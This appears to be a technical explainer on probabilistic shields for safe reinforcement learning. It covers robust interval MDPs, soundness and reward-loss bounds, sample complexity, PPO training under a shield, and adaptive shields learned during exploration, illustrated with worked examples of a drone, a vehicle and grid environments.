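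### An adversary that picks the worst probabilities

The intervals turn the MDP into an interval MDP. This is a type of robust MDP, a model in which each transition distribution is known only to lie in some set. Its analysis resembles the game behind the classical shield in section 1. The agent picks an action, and an imaginary adversary then picks transition probabilities within the intervals, aiming to cause an accident. This adversary is weaker than the one in the classical game, which could choose any possible outcome.

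The probabilities must still add up to 1, so the adversary can't set all of them to their most harmful bounds. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a survey of these models, covers the standard way to find the worst case. The adversary gives every next state its lower bound, then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous next state until it reaches its upper bound, then to the second most dangerous, and so on.

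For the drone in the gust, suppose the designer draws 1,000 samples each of hovering and landing, and the observed frequencies match the true probabilities exactly. The designer must estimate four unknown probabilities, three for hovering and one for landing, so each interval needs 98.75% confidence to give 95% confidence overall.

| Outcome of hovering for a second | Draws | Interval | Adversary's choice |
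|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 10 | 0.004 to 0.021 | 0.021 |
| No change | 900 | 0.874 to 0.922 | 0.910 |
| Wind drops | 90 | 0.069 to 0.115 | 0.069 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.947, which leaves 0.053 of probability to assign. The adversary raises the crash probability to its upper bound and assigns the rest to "no change", which keeps the drone in danger. The total risk x of hovering then satisfies x = 0.021 + 0.910x, so x is about 0.23, compared with a true risk of 0.1. For landing, the upper end of the interval is 0.18, compared with a true risk of 0.15. Landing therefore has the lower worst-case risk, although hovering is actually safer. With 100,000 draws for each action, the worst-case risk of hovering falls to 0.11, and hovering becomes the better option.

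The safety bound β now has to hold against the adversary. In every state that is not bad, it must satisfy

min over actions a of [ max over μ in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) · β(s′) ] ≤ β(s),

where 𝒫(s, a) is the set of plausible distributions for action a in state s, and μ is the one the adversary picks. In bad states, β is still 1. The left-hand side is the robust Bellman operator, which is the Bellman step from section 2 with an added maximum. Robust value iteration applies it over and over until the values settle. As before, stopping early from below gives a β that is too low. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses a version that first fixes the values of states whose outcome is certain and then keeps both a lower and an upper value for each remaining state.

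This calculation lets the adversary choose the transition probabilities separately for every state and action, a property known as (s, a)-rectangularity. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) explains that this property makes robust MDPs easier to solve but the results more conservative. If the same wind blows across the whole grid, its effects in neighbouring cells should be similar. But the adversary can still choose a north wind in one cell and a south wind in the next if that is worse for the drone.

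Even when the cells are independent, the adversary is more pessimistic than the data justify for any one route. Suppose a drone must cross 20 cells, each with a 1% chance of a crash, and 1,000 draws in each cell produce ten crashes. The true risk of the crossing is 18%. For an overall confidence of 95%, the upper limit in each cell is 2.4%, and the adversary uses that limit in all 20 cells, which puts the risk of the crossing at 38%. All 20 samples are very unlikely to have underestimated the risk by that much. Pooling them gives 200 crashes in 20,000 draws, which supports an upper limit of about 21% for the crossing.

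However, the pooled figure is valid only for a route chosen before the sampling. A shield has to cover every policy the agent might try, including those that head for cells where the samples happened to understate the risk. An agent that learns from reward may well find such cells, so a guarantee that holds however the agent behaves requires some of this pessimism.

### The guarantee for the true system

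The shield itself needs only one change. It still lets the agent choose a distribution ρ over pairs of an action a and a set of budgets v, but it now uses the worst-case expected budget in place of the true one:

Σ ρ(a, v) · [ max over μ in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) · v(s′) ] ≤ y.

If the true transition probabilities lie in the set, the true expected budget is at most this maximum. Every choice that passes the new test would then also pass the test in section 2, so the proof there applies unchanged.

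Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove in their soundness theorem that if the true transition function lies within the intervals and β at the start is at most p, the agent always has an allowed choice, and every policy that follows the shield has an accident probability of at most p in the true system. By the union bound, the intervals contain the true transition function with a probability of at least 1 − ψτ, so when β at the start is at most p, these guarantees hold with at least that confidence.

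The 95% refers to the random sampling from the simulator. If the designer repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh samples, at least 95% of the resulting shields would be sound, and each sound shield would protect every run of every policy during and after training. The rest would have no guarantee.

A strict accident limit therefore needs a high confidence. With p = 0.01 and a confidence of 95%, the strongest guarantee a designer can give before sampling is an accident probability of at most 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05, or about 6%. This is a worst case, since an interval that narrowly misses the true transition probability will usually push the accident probability only slightly above the limit. Raising the confidence widens the intervals only a little, by about a fifth in the bomb grid when going from 95% to 99.99%.

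### Sampling until the shield works

With too few samples, β at the start may exceed p even though the true system has safe policies. The designer then can't build the shield and would naturally draw more samples and try again.

Kueffner and colleagues show that recalculating a confidence interval after every batch of samples, and stopping when the result looks good, can invalidate the guarantee. A 95% interval is reliable for a number of draws fixed in advance, but each recalculation gives it another chance to miss the true probability. They prove that, for some true probabilities, a designer who recalculates after every draw without end is practically certain to compute an interval that misses the truth at some point. They found this mistake in most earlier methods for analysing unknown MDPs by repeated sampling.

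The simplest remedy is to plan the attempts and divide the permitted error among them, for example 2.5% for a first attempt with 1,000 draws and 2.5% for a second with 10,000. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, intervals that are all correct at the same time with the stated confidence, however many draws the designer makes. Because successive intervals share most of their data, a confidence sequence wastes less of the permitted error than treating each attempt as a new experiment. Their tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best.

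### The worked example with 100 and 10,000 draws

Suppose the designer of the system with states L and R knows the graph. "Careful" and "risky" each have a single outcome, so they need no intervals. The only unknown is the probability of moving to L from the start, and because the start has only two possible next states, one 95% interval covers the whole model.

After 100 draws that split 50 to 50, this probability could be anything from about 0.40 to 0.60. With full knowledge of the model, the best budgets were 1 for L and 0 for R. The adversary now sends the system to L with probability 0.6, so these budgets have an expected value of 0.6. This is above the limit of 0.5, and the shield refuses them. If the agent keeps the budget for R at 0, the budget for L can be at most

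0.5 / 0.6 = 5/6.

An agent with this budget takes the risky action in L with probability 5/6. The true system goes to L only half the time, so the true reward is 0.5 × 5/6, or about 0.417, instead of 0.5. The true accident probability is also 0.417, so the agent leaves 0.083 of the permitted risk unused.

| Draws from the start state | Interval for L | Worst-case value of budgets (1, 0) | Highest budget for L | True reward |
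|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.417 |
| 10,000 | 0.490 to 0.510 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.490 |
| Probability known | exactly 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.5 |

With 10,000 draws, the shield still narrowly refuses the budgets (1, 0), and the agent loses about 2% of the reward. This loss never quite reaches zero. The shield built from a point estimate was almost never exactly right, and its errors led instead to too much risk.

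Uncertainty limits the agent only if the agent gives different budgets to different next states. The budgets (0.5, 0.5) have an expected value of 0.5 whatever the transition probabilities are, so the shield allows them even after a single draw. They bring a reward of only 0.25 in this system because the agent wastes half of its risk on R.

### How much reward the intervals cost

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also bound the loss of reward for systems in general. If the total reward of a run, without discounting, always lies between −B and B, the best policy under the shield earns at most 2Bε less than the best safe policy in the true system, where

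ε = d / (d + c) + ηH / (κ + ηH).

The first fraction is the one from section 2, computed for the robust model. It measures the loss from an imprecise β: d is the largest gap between β and the exact worst-case value, and c is the slack at the start, p − β(start). The second fraction is new and measures the cost of not knowing the true probabilities. It has three ingredients:

- η is the largest distance between a true transition distribution and any plausible one, in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event.
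- H is an upper limit on the expected number of steps until the run has either had an accident or reached a part of the system where none can happen.
- κ is the safety margin of some cautious policy, whose accident probability is at most p − κ in every plausible model.

The proof compares two runs of the same policy, one in the true system and one in a plausible model. It matches their random outcomes so that the runs differ at any given step with probability at most η. Over an expected H steps, they differ at some point with probability at most ηH. A policy that just meets the limit in the true system can therefore exceed it by at most ηH in the plausible model. Before the run starts, the agent chooses randomly between this policy and the cautious one. If it picks the cautious one with probability ηH / (κ + ηH), the cautious policy's margin κ offsets the excess on average, and the combined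 policy meets the limit in the plausible model.

When rewards are discounted, the bound doesn't need H. If no single reward is larger than Z in size, the loss is at most 2Zε / (1 − γ), where ε is the smallest value, over all whole numbers T, of

d / (d + c) + γᵀ + (Tη + Δ) / (κ + Tη + Δ).

Here the agent follows the best policy for T steps, then switches to the policy with the lowest worst-case accident probability. Δ is the largest difference between the exact worst-case values and the exact values for the true system. The three terms account for the losses from an imprecise β, the reward given up after the switch, and the mismatch between the learned model and the true one. Switching later gives up less reward but leaves more steps in which the two models can differ.

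The first bound requires the learned model to have the same graph as the true one. Both bounds also require the abstract history to determine the full history, which is the condition on safety abstractions from section 2.

The bounds prove that the loss disappears as the intervals shrink, but they are usually too loose for planning. In the worked example with 100 draws, β is exact, so the first fraction is zero. With η = 0.1, H = 2, κ = 0.5 and B = 1, the bound on the loss is 0.57, which is more than the total achievable reward, while the actual loss is 0.083. With 10,000 draws, η falls to 0.01, the bound to 0.077 and the actual loss to 0.01.

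These figures use the true value of H, which is easy to see in a system this small. For larger systems, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give the formula H = N / (p_min)ᴺ, where N is the number of product states and p_min is the smallest transition probability in any plausible model. Even here, with a two-state automaton and 100 draws, the formula gives about 95,000. For the 4,950 product states of the bomb grid, it gives a value too large to use in practice. The error bound in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) has the same problem, since it also grows with powers of 1/p_min. The discounted version is not much more practical. With γ = 0.99, γᵀ falls below 0.05 only after about 300 steps, and with T that large, η must be far smaller than κ/300 for the last term to be small.

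None of this affects safety, because the soundness theorem doesn't depend on η, H or κ. A designer can also measure the reward a trained agent earns under the shield, which is more informative than either bound.

### How many simulator calls strict safety needs

A separate line of research studies how many simulator calls any method would need to solve a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises one expected total while keeping another above or below a limit. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) assumes a settable simulator and discounts both totals. It considers two goals, both of which require the final policy's reward to be within ε of the best. Relaxed feasibility allows the policy to violate the limit by up to ε, while strict feasibility allows no violation.

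With S states and A actions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of calls they need is

relaxed: SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²),

strict: SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε² ζ²).

The Slater constant ζ is the margin by which the most cautious policy meets the limit. Vaswani and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. The relaxed version needs no more simulator calls than learning without any constraint. The strict version needs more by a factor of 1 / ((1 − γ)ζ)², where (1 − γ)ζ is the margin as a share of the largest possible total. That is about 100 times as many calls if the margin is 10% of that total, and about 10,000 times as many if it is 1%.

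The extra samples are needed because the best policy may lie right at the limit, where a small error in estimating the constraint can make it appear to break the limit. The designer then has to settle for a safer policy, which can lose a lot of reward if the margin ζ is small. To keep the loss below ε, the constraint estimate has to be accurate to about ε(1 − γ)ζ.

Vaswani and colleagues achieve strict feasibility without intervals. They build a single model from point estimates and tighten the limit slightly to allow for estimation errors. This qualifies the argument against point estimates, since a margin on the limit can replace a margin on every probability. But their guarantee covers only the policy their algorithm returns. A shield has to cover every policy the agent might try during training, and they don't show that a margin of the same size would be enough.

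Their formulas also don't transfer directly to accident limits, because their constraint is discounted, while an accident counts in full whenever it happens. The dependence on the margin is likely to be similar, though, because κ plays much the same role in the bounds for shields. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves a lower bound for strict feasibility when the totals are undiscounted long-run averages. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) studies the same question for systems that a fixed set of features can describe, which matters when there are too many states to sample one by one.

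A settable simulator does not by itself greatly reduce the number of samples needed. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) studies agents that learn by running whole episodes of H steps from the start. Its algorithm finds a strictly feasible policy after about SAH⁵ / (ε²ζ²) episodes, which matches the lower bound for simulators if H replaces 1/(1 − γ). However, only the final policy is strictly feasible. The agent may exceed the limit while it is learning, and outside a simulator these violations would be real accidents.

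## Optimising a policy on the shielded simulator

The intervals and the safety bound β determine which choices the shield allows, but not which of them earn the most reward. To find those, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues first sample the simulator to build the shield, then train the agent on the same simulator with the shield switched on. Training needs less control over the simulator than sampling did, because it only requires running the full system, including its rewards, one episode at a time from the start.

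An agent trained without the shield would learn behaviour that the shield blocks when it is added afterwards. This is a reason to train with the shield even in a simulator, where accidents do no harm. In a bridge-crossing task from Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, an unshielded agent quickly learned to go straight up the grid to the goal. That route was too risky for the accident limit of 1%, so a shielded agent had to find a different one.

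### One step of the shielded simulator

The agent trains on a shielded simulator MDP whose states have the form (s, q, y), where s is the state of the simulator, q is the state of the automaton for the safety rule, and y is the remaining violation budget. The shield has to store only q and y.

An action in this MDP is a whole distribution ρ over pairs (a, v) of an ordinary action and a set of budgets, and the agent can pick any ρ that the shield allows. The probability of moving to (s′, q′, y′) is then

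Σ ρ(a, v) · P(s, a, s′),

where q′ is the state that the automaton enters after reading s′, and the sum runs over the pairs (a, v) that give (s′, q′) the budget y′.

The formula contains the unknown P, but the training program never has to evaluate it. The program can draw a next state with the correct probability as follows:

1. Draw a pair (a, v) from ρ.
2. Run the simulator for one step with action a, which returns s′ and a reward.
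3. Let the automaton read s′ and move to q′.
4. Set the new budget to v(s′, q′).

The program first uses the intervals to check whether the shield allows ρ, and then runs the simulator, which is the only step that depends on P. If the shield uses a safety abstraction, the program looks up the budget of the abstract state that contains s′.

### Why mixtures of two pairs are enough

Choosing a pair (a, v) gives a worst-case expected next budget. The shield allows a distribution ρ over pairs if the average of these worst-case values under ρ is at most y. The set of allowed distributions is convex, because the average under any mixture of two distributions lies between their two averages.

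MASA's *Probabilistic Shielding MiniPacman*, a tutorial for a software library of safe reinforcement learning methods, illustrates this with three actions priced at 0.02, 0.08 and 0.20 and a budget of 0.10. The possible mixtures of three actions form a triangle, with one action at each corner. The condition cuts off the corner of the third action, which leaves a shape with four corners:

- the first action alone,
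- the second action alone,
- the first and third actions, with a 44% chance of the third,
- the second and third actions, with a 17% chance of the third.

Every corner, or extreme point, of the allowed set mixes at most two pairs, however many are available. For example, suppose ρ mixes pairs with prices 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in the proportions 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Then ρ is halfway between choosing the middle pair for certain and mixing the other two evenly. Both of these have the same average price as ρ, so ρ is not a corner. Any mixture of three or more pairs can be split in this way, because its weights have to satisfy only two equations, one for their sum and one for the average price. Three or more weights can therefore be shifted in either of two opposite directions while still satisfying both equations.

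The expected reward of ρ is also a weighted average of the rewards from its pairs, so no allowed mixture has a higher expected reward than the best corner.

For fixed action probabilities, the allowed budgets form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues propose restricting the agent to these corners as well. This can reduce the reward, because a state's reward need not grow in proportion to its budget. Take the worked example from section 1, but suppose that "risky" earns 1 in both L and R and causes an accident only half the time. A budget of 0.5 is then enough to take the risky action every time, and a larger budget adds no reward. The best budgets for (L, R) are (0.5, 0.5), which give a reward of 1. The corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) give at most 0.5.

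### How PPO trains the agent

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues train the agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that uses two neural networks. The actor makes the choices, and the critic predicts how much reward will follow from each state.

PPO is a policy-gradient method, so it adjusts the actor's weights in the direction that raises the expected reward. The probability of a run is a product of the actor's probabilities and the transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The transition terms in the sum don't depend on the actor's weights, so their derivative with respect to those weights is zero. PPO therefore needs only sample runs and the probabilities that the actor gave to its choices.

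After each batch of runs, PPO changes the weights to increase the average of

min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − c, 1 + c) · A ).

Here r is the probability of a choice under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The advantage A estimates how much better the run went after that choice than the critic had predicted. The clip function keeps r between 1 − c and 1 + c, so making a good choice far more likely based on one batch brings no extra benefit. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall set c to 0.2 and use batches of 2,048 steps. The algorithm goes through each batch ten times in groups of 64 steps.

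In ordinary PPO, the program draws one action from the actor's probabilities and passes it to the environment. Under this shield, the actor outputs a mixture of actions, and the program checks the mixture and adds the budgets before drawing an action. Simpler shields are easier to connect to PPO. The pre-shield of Pranger and Könighofer, for example, only has to supply a true or false value for each action, but these values can't limit an action's probability.

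### Choosing the budgets with a common margin

The actor doesn't choose the budgets in this implementation. A fixed rule, or heuristic, raises the budgets of all next states above β by the same margin m, with a maximum of 1:

v(s′, q′) = min( β(s′, q′) + m, 1 ).

The program looks for the largest m that the shield allows. At each step:

1. The actor proposes a probability for each action.
2. The program computes the average price of this mixture with m = 0. If the price is above y, the program discards the mixture and uses a stored safe distribution instead.
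3. Otherwise, the program computes the breakpoints 1 − β(s′, q′), which are the margins at which the budget of some next state reaches 1, and sorts them.
4. The program goes through the breakpoints in order until the average price reaches y, then solves a linear equation for the exact margin.
5. The program sets the budgets, draws an action and runs the simulator.

The equation is linear because the price rises linearly between breakpoints. Adding the same margin m to every budget doesn't change which next states are worst for the agent, so the adversary chooses the same probabilities for every m.

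For the drone in the gust, the intervals from 1,000 draws gave hovering a worst case of 0.021 for a crash, 0.910 for no change and 0.069 for the wind dropping. The safest option was landing, with a worst-case risk of 0.18, so β is 0.18 in the gust, 1 after a crash and 0 once the wind has dropped. Suppose the drone has a budget of 0.25 and the actor proposes hovering. With m = 0, the price is

0.021 × 1 + 0.910 × 0.18 + 0.069 × 0 ≈ 0.185.

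The crash budget can't rise, so each unit of margin adds 0.910 + 0.069 = 0.979 to the required budget. The largest allowed margin is therefore (0.25 − 0.185) / 0.979, or about 0.067. If the gust continues, the drone's next budget is 0.247. If the wind drops, its next budget is 0.067, though it may not need this because it is already safe.

The budget shrinks a little with every second of hovering. After about 17 seconds it is below 0.185, and the program replaces any further proposal to hover with the stored distribution, which selects landing.

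The stored distribution is the fallback from section 2, now chosen against the adversary. The program can save this distribution while computing β, and the shield always allows it.

The switch to the fallback is abrupt. In stage 2 of the vehicle example from section 2, with a budget of 0.111, the program accepts the actor's proposal if it gives going fast a probability of 12%, but at 13% the vehicle goes slowly for certain. PPO can still learn, because it treats the replacement as part of the environment. But every proposal above the limit has the same effect, so the actor can't learn from the rewards how far above the limit it was.

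### What the common margin costs

In the original worked example, β is 0 in both L and R, so the heuristic gives both states the same budget. With a limit of 0.5, each gets 0.5, and the agent earns 0.25 instead of the 0.5 that budgets of 1 for L and 0 for R would allow. Further training can't recover the lost reward, because the start state has only one action and the actor doesn't influence the budgets. More samples can't recover it either. Even with only 100 draws, uncertainty about the transition probabilities reduced the best reward under the shield from 0.5 to 0.417, a smaller loss than the heuristic causes.

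The loss can be larger in systems with more branches. For example, the start state might lead to ten equally likely states, with a risk limit of 0.1 and only one state where taking risks increases the reward. The best policy gives that state the full risk budget of 1 and earns an expected reward of 0.1. The heuristic gives each state a budget of 0.1, so the agent earns 0.01.

Heck and colleagues note that probabilistic safety concerns the whole tree of possible runs, while a shield observes only one path through it. Once the system is in L, the shield can't reclaim the budget it reserved for R. The agent has to divide its budget well before it knows where the system will go.

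A common margin works well when extra risk is about equally useful everywhere. In the variant where "risky" is useful in both L and R, a common margin gives the best budgets, (0.5, 0.5), which are not at a corner of the polytope.

The heuristic also uses the same budgets for every action in a mixture, although the shield allows different budgets for each action. When the transition probabilities are known, sharing budgets does not in itself reduce the best achievable reward. The original shield of Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall has the same restriction, and the optimality theorem in section 2 holds for it. With intervals, sharing may reduce the best achievable reward, because the adversary can choose different probabilities for each action.

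The safety guarantee still holds under all these simplifications, because it covers every policy that makes only allowed choices, and both the common margin and the fallback produce allowed choices. The optimality theorem doesn't apply to the heuristic, because the heuristic can reach only some of the policies that the shield allows. In the worked example, the theorem's bound on the loss is zero when the probabilities are known and β is exact, but the heuristic still loses half the reward.

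### Letting the agent choose its budgets

In the 2025 version of the shield, for known transition probabilities, the agent chooses the budgets itself. This raises a practical problem: a neural network has a fixed number of outputs, while the number of corners of the allowed set changes with the budgets. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall solve this by having the agent name a first-choice action i, a second-choice action j and a budget for each next state. The program converts these into a mixture:

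- If action i is affordable on its own, the agent takes it.
- If only j is affordable, the program mixes the two, with the largest affordable share of i.
- If neither is affordable, the program averages the corners of the allowed set, giving more weight to those closer to i or j.

Every corner lies on a line between two actions, so some choice of i and j produces it. In the tutorial's example, an agent that names the third action first and the first action second takes the third action 44% of the time. If it names the third action twice, the averaging rule still gives that action a probability of 20%, whereas the 2026 fallback would drop it entirely. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall designed the conversion to respond as smoothly as possible to the agent's choices, to avoid unstable learning. For the vehicle in stage 2, the agent can name "fast" first and "slow" second, with a budget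 of 0.1 for stage 3, and the program calculates the 12%.

This freedom gives the agent a larger set of choices, whereas with the common margin it has no budgets to learn. In the MASA tutorial, each budget can take one of 11 levels, so an agent with five actions and four possible next states has 5 × 5 × 11⁴ = 366,025 combinations to choose from. The network can choose each entry separately, which requires only 54 outputs, but it still has to learn which combinations work well.

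In the 2025 experiments, the shielded agent was able to learn the budgets. It earned the maximum reward of 1, or almost 1, within 100,000 steps in two grids with bombs and two bridge-crossing tasks, the largest of which had 900 states. It learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO in most tasks and much more slowly in the bridge crossings, where the limit ruled out the direct route.

MASA's *Probabilistic Shielding*, the documentation for this implementation, lists known safety dynamics as a requirement. However, the conversion needs only an expected budget for each action, and a designer could use the worst-case value from the intervals. In the worked example with 100 draws, an agent choosing budgets in steps of 0.1 could then give L a budget of 0.8 and R a budget of 0. The worst-case expected budget would be 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, which is within the limit, and the agent would earn 0.4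 instead of 0.25.

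## Learning the shield during exploration or from recorded data

The methods in sections 3 and 4 need a simulator that the designer can place in any state. Without one, the samples have to come from the real system. In section 3, 1,000 samples each of hovering and landing were too few to show that hovering is safer in a gust. Collecting those samples on a real drone would cause about 10 crashes from hovering and 150 from landing, and they would cover only one state.

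The risk of accidents during sampling is the best argument for the approach of Brorholt and colleagues. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues protects the agent only after sampling is finished. If sampling is the dangerous part, estimation, shielding and learning have to run together, so that even a rough early shield can prevent some accidents. Learning the shield during exploration also concentrates the samples where the agent needs them. An agent that crosses a map on the left doesn't need accurate probabilities for the right-hand side, and measuring them could cause needless accidents.

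Brorholt and colleagues set three goals: a final policy that meets the safety threshold, a high reward, and few accidents during training. They acknowledge that the third goal conflicts with the other two. An agent that avoids everything uncertain has few accidents, but it may never discover a route that is both faster and safer.

The earlier *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) assumes even less prior knowledge, since the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible. The agent records its runs, and the IOAlergia algorithm turns them into an MDP by merging histories with statistically similar continuations. A shield computed from this MDP looks two steps ahead and uses a relative threshold, like the δ-shields in section 2. The agent then explores under the shield, and its new runs produce a better model and a better shield. During training, the shield treats actions missing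 from the model as harmless, so it can block only dangers that the agent has already met. In a case study on slippery grid worlds, the shields improved along with the learned models and prevented many safety violations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, 2024) does without such a model and reports about 50% fewer safety violations during training.

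### How the adaptive shield works

The algorithm of Brorholt and colleagues starts from a known transition graph. It keeps a table of how often each transition has occurred and works as follows:

1. Every u episodes, it estimates the transition probabilities from the table and computes a new shield.
2. At each step, with probability 1 − ε, the agent takes the action that its policy rates highest among those the shield allows.
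3. With probability ε, the agent instead picks at random from all actions, including those the shield would block.
4. The algorithm adds the observed transition to the table and uses the reward to improve the policy.

At the end it returns the policy, the last shield and the estimated model.

An action's risk is the lowest probability of an accident within h steps that any policy could achieve after taking that action. The shield allows every action whose risk is at most θ. If there are none, a fallback rule allows the safest action and any other whose risk is within κ of the lowest. In most of the experiments, h is 100, θ is 0.05 and κ is 0.01. With these values, the shield allows an action with a 4% risk. If the available risks are 8%, 8.5% and 12%, the agent may choose either of the first two actions.

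This shield does not track past risks, so they can add up, as they did for the vehicle in section 2. It also does not account for accidents more than h steps away. The value θ therefore limits the risk of each decision, but the accident probability of a whole run can be higher.

### Three ways to estimate the probabilities

Brorholt and colleagues compare three estimators. Suppose the agent has taken an action N times in some state, k of those times led to a particular next state, and the graph contains m possible next states.

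The first estimator is a smoothed point estimate:

(k + w − 1) / (N + m(w − 1)).

With w = 10, the value used in the experiments, this adds nine imaginary draws to every possible outcome. Before any real draws, all outcomes count as equally likely, so the estimated chance of the drone in the gust crashing is one in three for each second of hovering. After 1,000 draws with 10 crashes, the estimate is 1.85%, still nearly twice the true value of 1%. The method has no explicit margin for error, but smoothing makes rare accidents look more common than they are.

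The second estimator puts a Hoeffding interval around the point estimate, with the margin given in section 3. The permitted error probabilities for the individual transitions add up to 10% for the whole model. In a model with 1,000 uncertain transitions, reducing the margin to 0.05 takes about 2,000 visits to the same state and action, and that margin is still equal to the limit θ.

Of the three, only the Hoeffding intervals come with a guarantee for finite data. The adaptive algorithm weakens this guarantee because the number of visits depends on what the agent has experienced, and because the repeated updates cause the problem that Kueffner and colleagues identified (section 3).

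The third estimator uses linearly updated intervals, which come from Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*. It starts with a prior interval from l to u and treats it as if it rested on n earlier draws. After N real draws, the new interval runs from

(n·l + k) / (n + N) to (n·u + k) / (n + N).

In the full version, n is a range, from 5 to 10 in most of the experiments. The formula uses the upper value when the data agree with the prior interval and the lower value when they conflict, so conflicting data have more influence. The interval can widen again after a conflict, which is useful if the environment changes during training.

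These intervals are narrow, but they often miss the true probability. In the worked example from section 1, the system moves to L with probability 0.5. The table below uses a prior interval from almost 0 to almost 1, n = 10, and draws split evenly between L and R. The last column gives the chance that the linearly updated interval from a new random sample would contain the true value.

| Draws | Hoeffding interval (95%) | Linearly updated interval | Chance of containing 0.5 |
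|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.364 to 0.636 | 0.455 to 0.545 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 0.486 to 0.514 | 0.4995 to 0.5005 | 9% |

With more data, the linearly updated interval becomes less likely to contain the true probability, because a hundred times as many draws make it about a hundred times narrower but shrink the typical sampling error only by a factor of ten. The interval still converges to the true probability, since its errors become small. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) acknowledges that a model learned this way may not include the true one, but reports that in practice the method has given tighter results that were still correct.

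### Why a cautious shield can stay wrong

When each transition probability is estimated as an interval, each action has a range of possible risks. A pessimistic shield uses the top of the range, like the robust shield in section 3, and an optimistic shield uses the bottom. For example, if an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a pessimistic shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it.

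A pessimistic shield blocks actions that the agent has hardly tried as well as actions that have proved dangerous. When the data come from the agent's own behaviour, a blocked action produces no new data, so its interval stays wide and the next shield blocks it again. With a settable simulator, the designer can easily correct this excessive caution by drawing more samples of the action.

Suppose an agent can take two routes and the limit on accident risk is 5%. The agent has used the first route often enough to narrow its risk to between 7% and 9%. The second route has a true risk of only 2%, but the agent has rarely tried it, so its estimated range is 0% to 30%. A pessimistic shield uses the upper bounds, 9% and 30%. Both exceed the limit, so the fallback rule allows only the first route, although it is about four times as dangerous. An optimistic shield uses the lower bounds, 7% and 0%,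 and allows only the second route. If the second route were in fact dangerous, accidents there would raise its lower bound until the shield blocked it.

An optimistic shield therefore tends to produce the data that correct its errors, but some of those data come from accidents. The method of Suilen and colleagues uses the optimistic reading to explore and the pessimistic reading to compute the policy it returns. It doesn't use a shield while collecting data.

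Brorholt and colleagues mostly use a pessimistic shield, but they let random exploration ignore it so that they can keep collecting data. In their experiments, 5% of steps are random. When they instead limited random choices to the actions that the shield allows, the agent tended to stop exploring once the shield had found one acceptable route. This route was good enough in some environments, but in two of the five the agent missed better ones.

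Unshielded exploration provides no safety guarantee during training. If the agent takes a random, unshielded action in 5% of steps, the chance of at least one such action is 64% in an episode of 20 steps and over 99% in an episode of 100 steps. Many of these actions are harmless, but nothing limits the damage from the others. Suppose the agent has to choose once between a safe road and a road with a 40% risk of an accident. Even with a perfect shield on its other actions, it takes the dangerous road in 2.5% of episodes. This causes about 100 accidents in 10,000 episodes, compared with about 4,000 for an agent that always takes the dangerous road. This accident rate may be acceptable for a cleaning robot that bumps into furniture, but not for a passenger aircraft.

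Random steps also explore inefficiently. In a state with four actions, the agent randomly picks any particular blocked action in only 1.25% of visits. If a better route begins with two blocked actions, the agent takes both in about 1 in 6,400 attempts. Brorholt and colleagues suggest directing exploration towards states and actions with little data, or starting with an optimistic shield and making it stricter over time, but they haven't tested either idea.

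### Results in five environments

Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations of their method and the comparison methods, with 100 repetitions of each run. They took one of the five environments from earlier work and designed the other four for this study:

- Aircraft (1,665 states): the agent must keep a minimum vertical distance from another plane that changes altitude at random.
- Antlion (400 states): an ant must get around a predator to reach a goal, and it is more likely to slip towards the predator the closer it gets.
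- Sinkholes (400 states): the agent moves between holes to reach one of several goals with different rewards.
- Crossroads (202 states): the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but riskier one, then follows it for 100 steps.
- Gravity (2,000 states): the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that can pull it in, and it can leave early through an exit.

The agents used Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every state. Brorholt and colleagues compared the agent using the adaptive shield with an unshielded agent that received a penalty for accidents and an agent using the same kind of shield computed from the true probabilities. They measured each final policy's reward over 1,000 episodes and calculated its accident probability from the true model.

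The penalty alone didn't make the unshielded agent safe. In the crossroads environment, it took the risky road, with an average reward of 9.57 and an accident probability of 40.1%. With the adaptive shield in its usual configuration (linearly updated intervals and the pessimistic reading), the agent took the safe road, earned 5.12 and had no accidents.

In the gravity environment, the unshielded agent earned a reward of 30.35 but had an accident in 99.2% of episodes. The shield with the true probabilities reduced accidents to 4.5% of episodes and the reward to 19.86. The adaptive shield, which did not know the probabilities, had a slightly lower accident rate of 3.9%, but its agent earned only 8.27, less than half the reward with the true probabilities.

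During training, the agent with the adaptive shield had about as many accidents as the one with the exact-model shield in most environments, even though the adaptive shield was still learning the probabilities. This is the strongest evidence for the approach. However, both agents also made random moves that ignored the shield, so the comparison doesn't show how many accidents a fully shielded agent would have avoided. The study also didn't compare either agent with one whose shield came from simulator samples.

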